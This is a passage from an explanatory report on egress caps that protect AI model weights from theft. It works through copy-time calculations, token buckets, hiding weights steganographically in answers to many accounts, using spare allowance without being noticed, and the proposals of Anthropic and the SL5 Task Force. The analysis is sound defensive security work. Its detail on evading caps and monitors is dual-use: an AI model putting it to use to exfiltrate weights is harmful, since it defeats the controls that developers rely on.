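A provider can also set the cap below the highest peak and let some work wait. If demand exceeds the cap by 20 per cent for ten minutes, the backlog at the end is two minutes long. Someone watching an answer appear would find that delay frustrating, but a customer who has submitted 50,000 documents for overnight processing would not notice it. Putting such jobs at the back of the queue lowers the peak without turning anyone away.

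### Rates, quotas and short bursts

A plain rate limit has to be high enough for the busiest second of the year, so an intruder can send data at that rate all year. An operator can avoid this by combining a low long-run rate with a burst allowance. Network engineers call the usual method a token bucket (these tokens are unrelated to a language model's). The bucket holds at most S bytes of credit and fills at r bytes per second. Each outgoing byte uses up one byte of credit, and when the bucket is empty, data can leave at no more than r bytes per second.

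In any period of t seconds, at most S + r × t bytes can leave. The copy time is therefore

(W − S) / r

One DeepSeek node sends out an average of 59.2 KB per second. If its operator sets r at 1.25 times the average, or 74 KB per second, and S at 1 GB, a node with a full bucket can send out twice its average output for 6.3 hours before the limit takes effect. If the rest of the day is quiet enough to keep the daily average at 59.2 KB per second, the bucket refills in less than eight hours. The copy time is 105 days, and the burst allowance shortens it by only a few hours. A plain rate limit at twice the average would allow the same busy period but reduce the copy time to 66 days.

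The allowance shortens the copy time so little here because 1 GB is a tiny part of 671 GB. For the whole fleet, running at twice the average for the same 6.3 hours would require an allowance of about 131 GB, a fifth of the weights, and would reduce the copy time from 19 hours to 15. An allowance for one hour would be 21 GB and would shorten the copy time by about 36 minutes. At that scale, the operator can allow bursts of about an hour without shortening the copy time much, but the long-run rate still has to cover most of the daily cycle.

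A quota that resets at midnight is weaker than a token bucket with the same average rate, because an intruder can use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after. A quota larger than the weights is worse still. A daily quota set at twice the fleet's average for plain text would be 1,344 GB, enough for two complete copies, and one fast network port could send out the first copy in 13 seconds. A quota that large also needs a rate limit.

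Different equipment can enforce the two limits. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests using cables that physically cannot exceed a certain upload rate, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if everything else failed. To track the total, he would split the light in the fibre-optic cable and send it to several independent counters. Some of these could be made by an unusual process, in case someone has tampered with the standard parts, and they could show the total on an attached screen without an internet connection.

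Slow cables are ordinary products. The original 10 Mbit/s form of Ethernet carries 1.25 MB per second, so copying DeepSeek's weights over it would take 6.2 days. It could easily carry the fleet's compressed output, which averages 2.9 Mbit/s, but not its plain text, at 62 Mbit/s.

### The reference model at twice its average output

The calculations below set the cap at twice the average output, with no burst allowance, and let the intruder use all of it. For one DeepSeek node:

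- 14,800 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 2 = 118,400 bytes per second
- 671 GB / 118,400 bytes per second = 5.67 million seconds, or 66 days

With answers compressed to 1.5 bits per token, the cap can fall to 5,550 bytes per second, and the copy time rises to 1,399 days, or 3.8 years.

The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for more nodes and for a GB300 rack with 72 chips, which represents current hardware. The two rack rows use output rates given earlier: about 99,000 tokens per second in the InferenceX benchmark, with long prompts and fast answers, and 676,283 in the MLPerf offline test. The last two columns assume that the thief can shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, or 168 GB. This is 2 bits per parameter for DeepSeek-V3, a cautious assumption for a defender.

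| Behind the cap | Cap for plain text | Copy time, plain text | Copy time, 1.5 bits per token | Plain text, quarter-size weights | 1.5 bits per token, quarter-size weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 118 KB/s | 66 days | 3.8 years | 16 days | 350 days |
| 10 nodes | 1.18 MB/s | 6.6 days | 140 days | 39 hours | 35 days |
| Whole fleet | 15.6 MB/s | 12 hours | 11 days | 3 hours | 2.7 days |
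| 1 GB300 rack, InferenceX | 0.79 MB/s | 9.8 days | 210 days | 2.5 days | 52 days |
| 1 GB300 rack, MLPerf | 5.4 MB/s | 34 hours | 31 days | 8.6 hours | 7.7 days |

With plain text, the whole fleet's cap gives the defender about one night to stop a theft. If the alarm goes off at eight in the evening and nobody acts on it until morning, the weights will already have been stolen. Compression extends this to 11 days, which is long enough for an investigation. But by the formula of Brown and colleagues, a defender with a 10 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day would still lose the weights about one time in three.

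Larger providers have less time before a full copy of the weights could leave. At the middle estimate for OpenAI's API traffic in March 2026, a service with 2 TB of weights sends out plain text equal to 2.2 times the size of its weights each day. Under a cap at twice that average, a copy could leave in about five and a half hours, or in just under five days if the cap is based on compressed text.

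The MLPerf row is too pessimistic, because its cap is twice the output of a rack already running at full load, and no live service would need that much. A cap equal to the measured output would double the copy times in that row. Chips of the same generation can also produce very different amounts of text. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured on ordinary B300 servers with long prompts, 72 chips would produce about 14,200 tokens per second, slightly less than one DeepSeek node, and with a cap at twice that rate, copying the weights would take 68 days. An operator should therefore base the cap on its own measured traffic rather than on the number of chips alone.

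### Which assumption moves the result most

The next table starts from the case of the whole fleet with plain text, where the copy time is 12 hours, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | New copy time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The cap covers one node instead of the fleet | 66 days | 131 times longer |
| The operator compresses answers to 1.5 bits per token | 11 days | 21 times longer |
| The intruder can use only a tenth of the allowance | 5 days | 10 times longer |
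| The cap is 1.25 times the average instead of twice | 19 hours | 1.6 times longer |
| The thief shrinks the weights to a quarter | 3 hours | 4 times shorter |
| Traffic grows tenfold and the cap follows | 1.2 hours | 10 times shorter |
| The cap counts network packets with one token in each | 8 minutes | 90 times shorter |

The number of nodes behind one cap has the largest effect in this table. The form of the output has an even wider range overall, since single-token packets send 1,920 times as many bytes per token as compressed text. Headroom, such as the choice between allowing 1.5 or 2 times the peak, matters least.

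The operator can choose how many nodes share a cap by dividing the fleet into groups, each with its own outbound connection. In DeepSeek's arrangement, the smallest group with a complete copy of the weights is 18 decode nodes. With a cap at twice such a group's average output, stealing the weights would take 3.6 days with plain text and 78 days with compression, compared with 12 hours and 11 days for the whole fleet.

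Separate caps only work if an intruder who gets into one group cannot get into the others. The groups run the same software, so a flaw that opens one probably opens them all, and a stolen administrator password may work everywhere. If the intruder copies a seventh of the weights from each of seven groups, the copy time is back to about 12 hours. The groups therefore need separate administrators and credentials as well as separate cables, and the operator loses some of the efficiency of running one large fleet.

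### How much of the allowance an intruder can use

One objection to output caps is that large fleets send out too much text for any cap to matter, and the arithmetic supports this for plain text. Greenblatt replies that an intruder can rarely use most of the output, because that would require tampering with a large part of all traffic, or generating huge amounts of fake traffic, for a long time without anyone noticing.

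The strength of this reply depends on which part of the allowance the intruder uses. With a cap at twice the average, half of the allowance is unused on a typical day. For DeepSeek's fleet, that half is 672 GB of plain text per day, enough for a complete copy of the weights. An intruder who used only this half would not change any customer's answer, so no customer would complain.

The operator would have to catch this by counting. Rinberg and colleagues recommend letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. The operator can also compare the bytes sent with the tokens billed. If an alarm goes off whenever output exceeds the expected amount by 5 per cent, an intruder who stays under it can take about 34 GB per day, so copying the weights takes 20 days instead of one. Like the cap, the alarm has to run on machines that the intruder does not control.

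The other option is to hide the weights in answers. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief opens many customer accounts and receives the stolen data as replies. Their formula for the copy time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction of that size that remains after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data that can carry hidden content.

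If an answer has to look like ordinary text, s is small, about 5 per cent at 1.5 bits of information per 32-bit token. Suppose a thief wants to copy DeepSeek's 671 GB of weights without further compression, using 100,000 accounts that each receive 30 KB per day, the average in Brown and colleagues' text scenario. Together the accounts would receive 150 MB of hidden data per day, and the copy would take 12 years. With 10,000 accounts that each receive 4 MB per day, as much as a heavy professional user, it would take 335 days. Those accounts would receive 6 per cent of everything the fleet sends out, which ought to be noticeable.

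Greenblatt's point that users will notice strange answers applies only to real customers' traffic, because nobody reads the answers sent to the thief's own accounts. Unless the operator checks those answers, s can be close to 1, and the 10,000 heavy accounts would receive the whole model in 17 days. In one test on a model with 30 billion parameters, such checks slowed the leak more than 200-fold, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

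The objection is right about caps used alone but too pessimistic about caps combined with monitoring. Even if a service sends out as much text each day as the size of the model's weights, it can still force a thief to take weeks or months if someone counts the traffic and examines a sample of it. Without any cap, the thief could send the weights out in seconds.

### What developers practise and propose

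Anthropic's egress controls, which the company called "preliminary" in May 2025 and describes as one of more than 100 security measures, follow this combined approach. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expects to lower its rate limits over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to finish copying the weights unnoticed. This is the days-to-weeks case of Rinberg and colleagues, which requires copying the weights to take longer than detecting the theft. That is far easier to achieve than keeping a model's lifetime output smaller than its weights.

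The announcement gives no rate or copy time, so outsiders cannot check how close the company is. It does mention that to set a limit, Anthropic had to find out which data flows leave its internal systems and why, and that this has also helped it detect and respond to other problems.

Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), lists egress limits alongside two-party authorization, control over the software on employees' computers, and stricter procedures for changes. Together, these controls are meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers. A capable state could be more patient, and it might compromise the device that enforces the cap.

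In the April 2026 paper on compressing answers, Rinberg and four colleagues call egress limits a promising defence and present compression as a way to make them stricter. Two of the colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, work at Anthropic, but the paper is research and does not describe limits that the company uses.

The SL5 Task Force has the most demanding proposal. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to stop attackers with the resources of about 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years of time. It places the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network within a single building, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave it. The draft gives no number for the limit, so each organisation would set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, to make theft take unacceptably long. The heads of security at OpenAI and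 Fluidstack and the deputy head of security at Anthropic contributed to the draft, which includes a note that this does not mean they endorse it.

The draft's condition that models be substantially larger than the outputs they need to send is equivalent to h × P < W / T. DeepSeek's public service would not have met it with plain text. The task force's SL5 network avoids this problem because it does not serve the public and has no connection to outside networks. Its main intended user is a company that earns more by using its models for internal AI research than by having them answer customers.

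Stealing the weights from such a company would take much longer. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive 1 million tokens per day from a model with 2 TB of weights. As plain text, that is 4 GB per day, or an average of 46 KB per second. If most of it is sent during working hours, the peak might be three times the average. A cap at 1.5 times that peak would be 208 KB per second, and copying the weights out would take 111 days. If the text were compressed and the cap lowered to match, it would take six and a half years.

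AI agents could use up this margin. In the draft's design, models run their experiments outside the enclave, so every command they write must cross its boundary. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second continuously, they send out 2 MB of plain text per second. A cap with no headroom above that rate would still let 2 TB of weights out in less than 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that the strong model send out only high-level plans and that weaker models outside the enclave carry them out. They also suggest removing the reasoning from answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside.

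A hardware cap slows the company's own transfers as much as a thief's. At 208 KB per second, sending an updated 2 TB model to another site over the network would take the same 111 days. The draft requires staff to use encrypted storage devices to carry anything too large for the line, and it forbids direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. They mention, as a speculative idea, that the sites could train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day.
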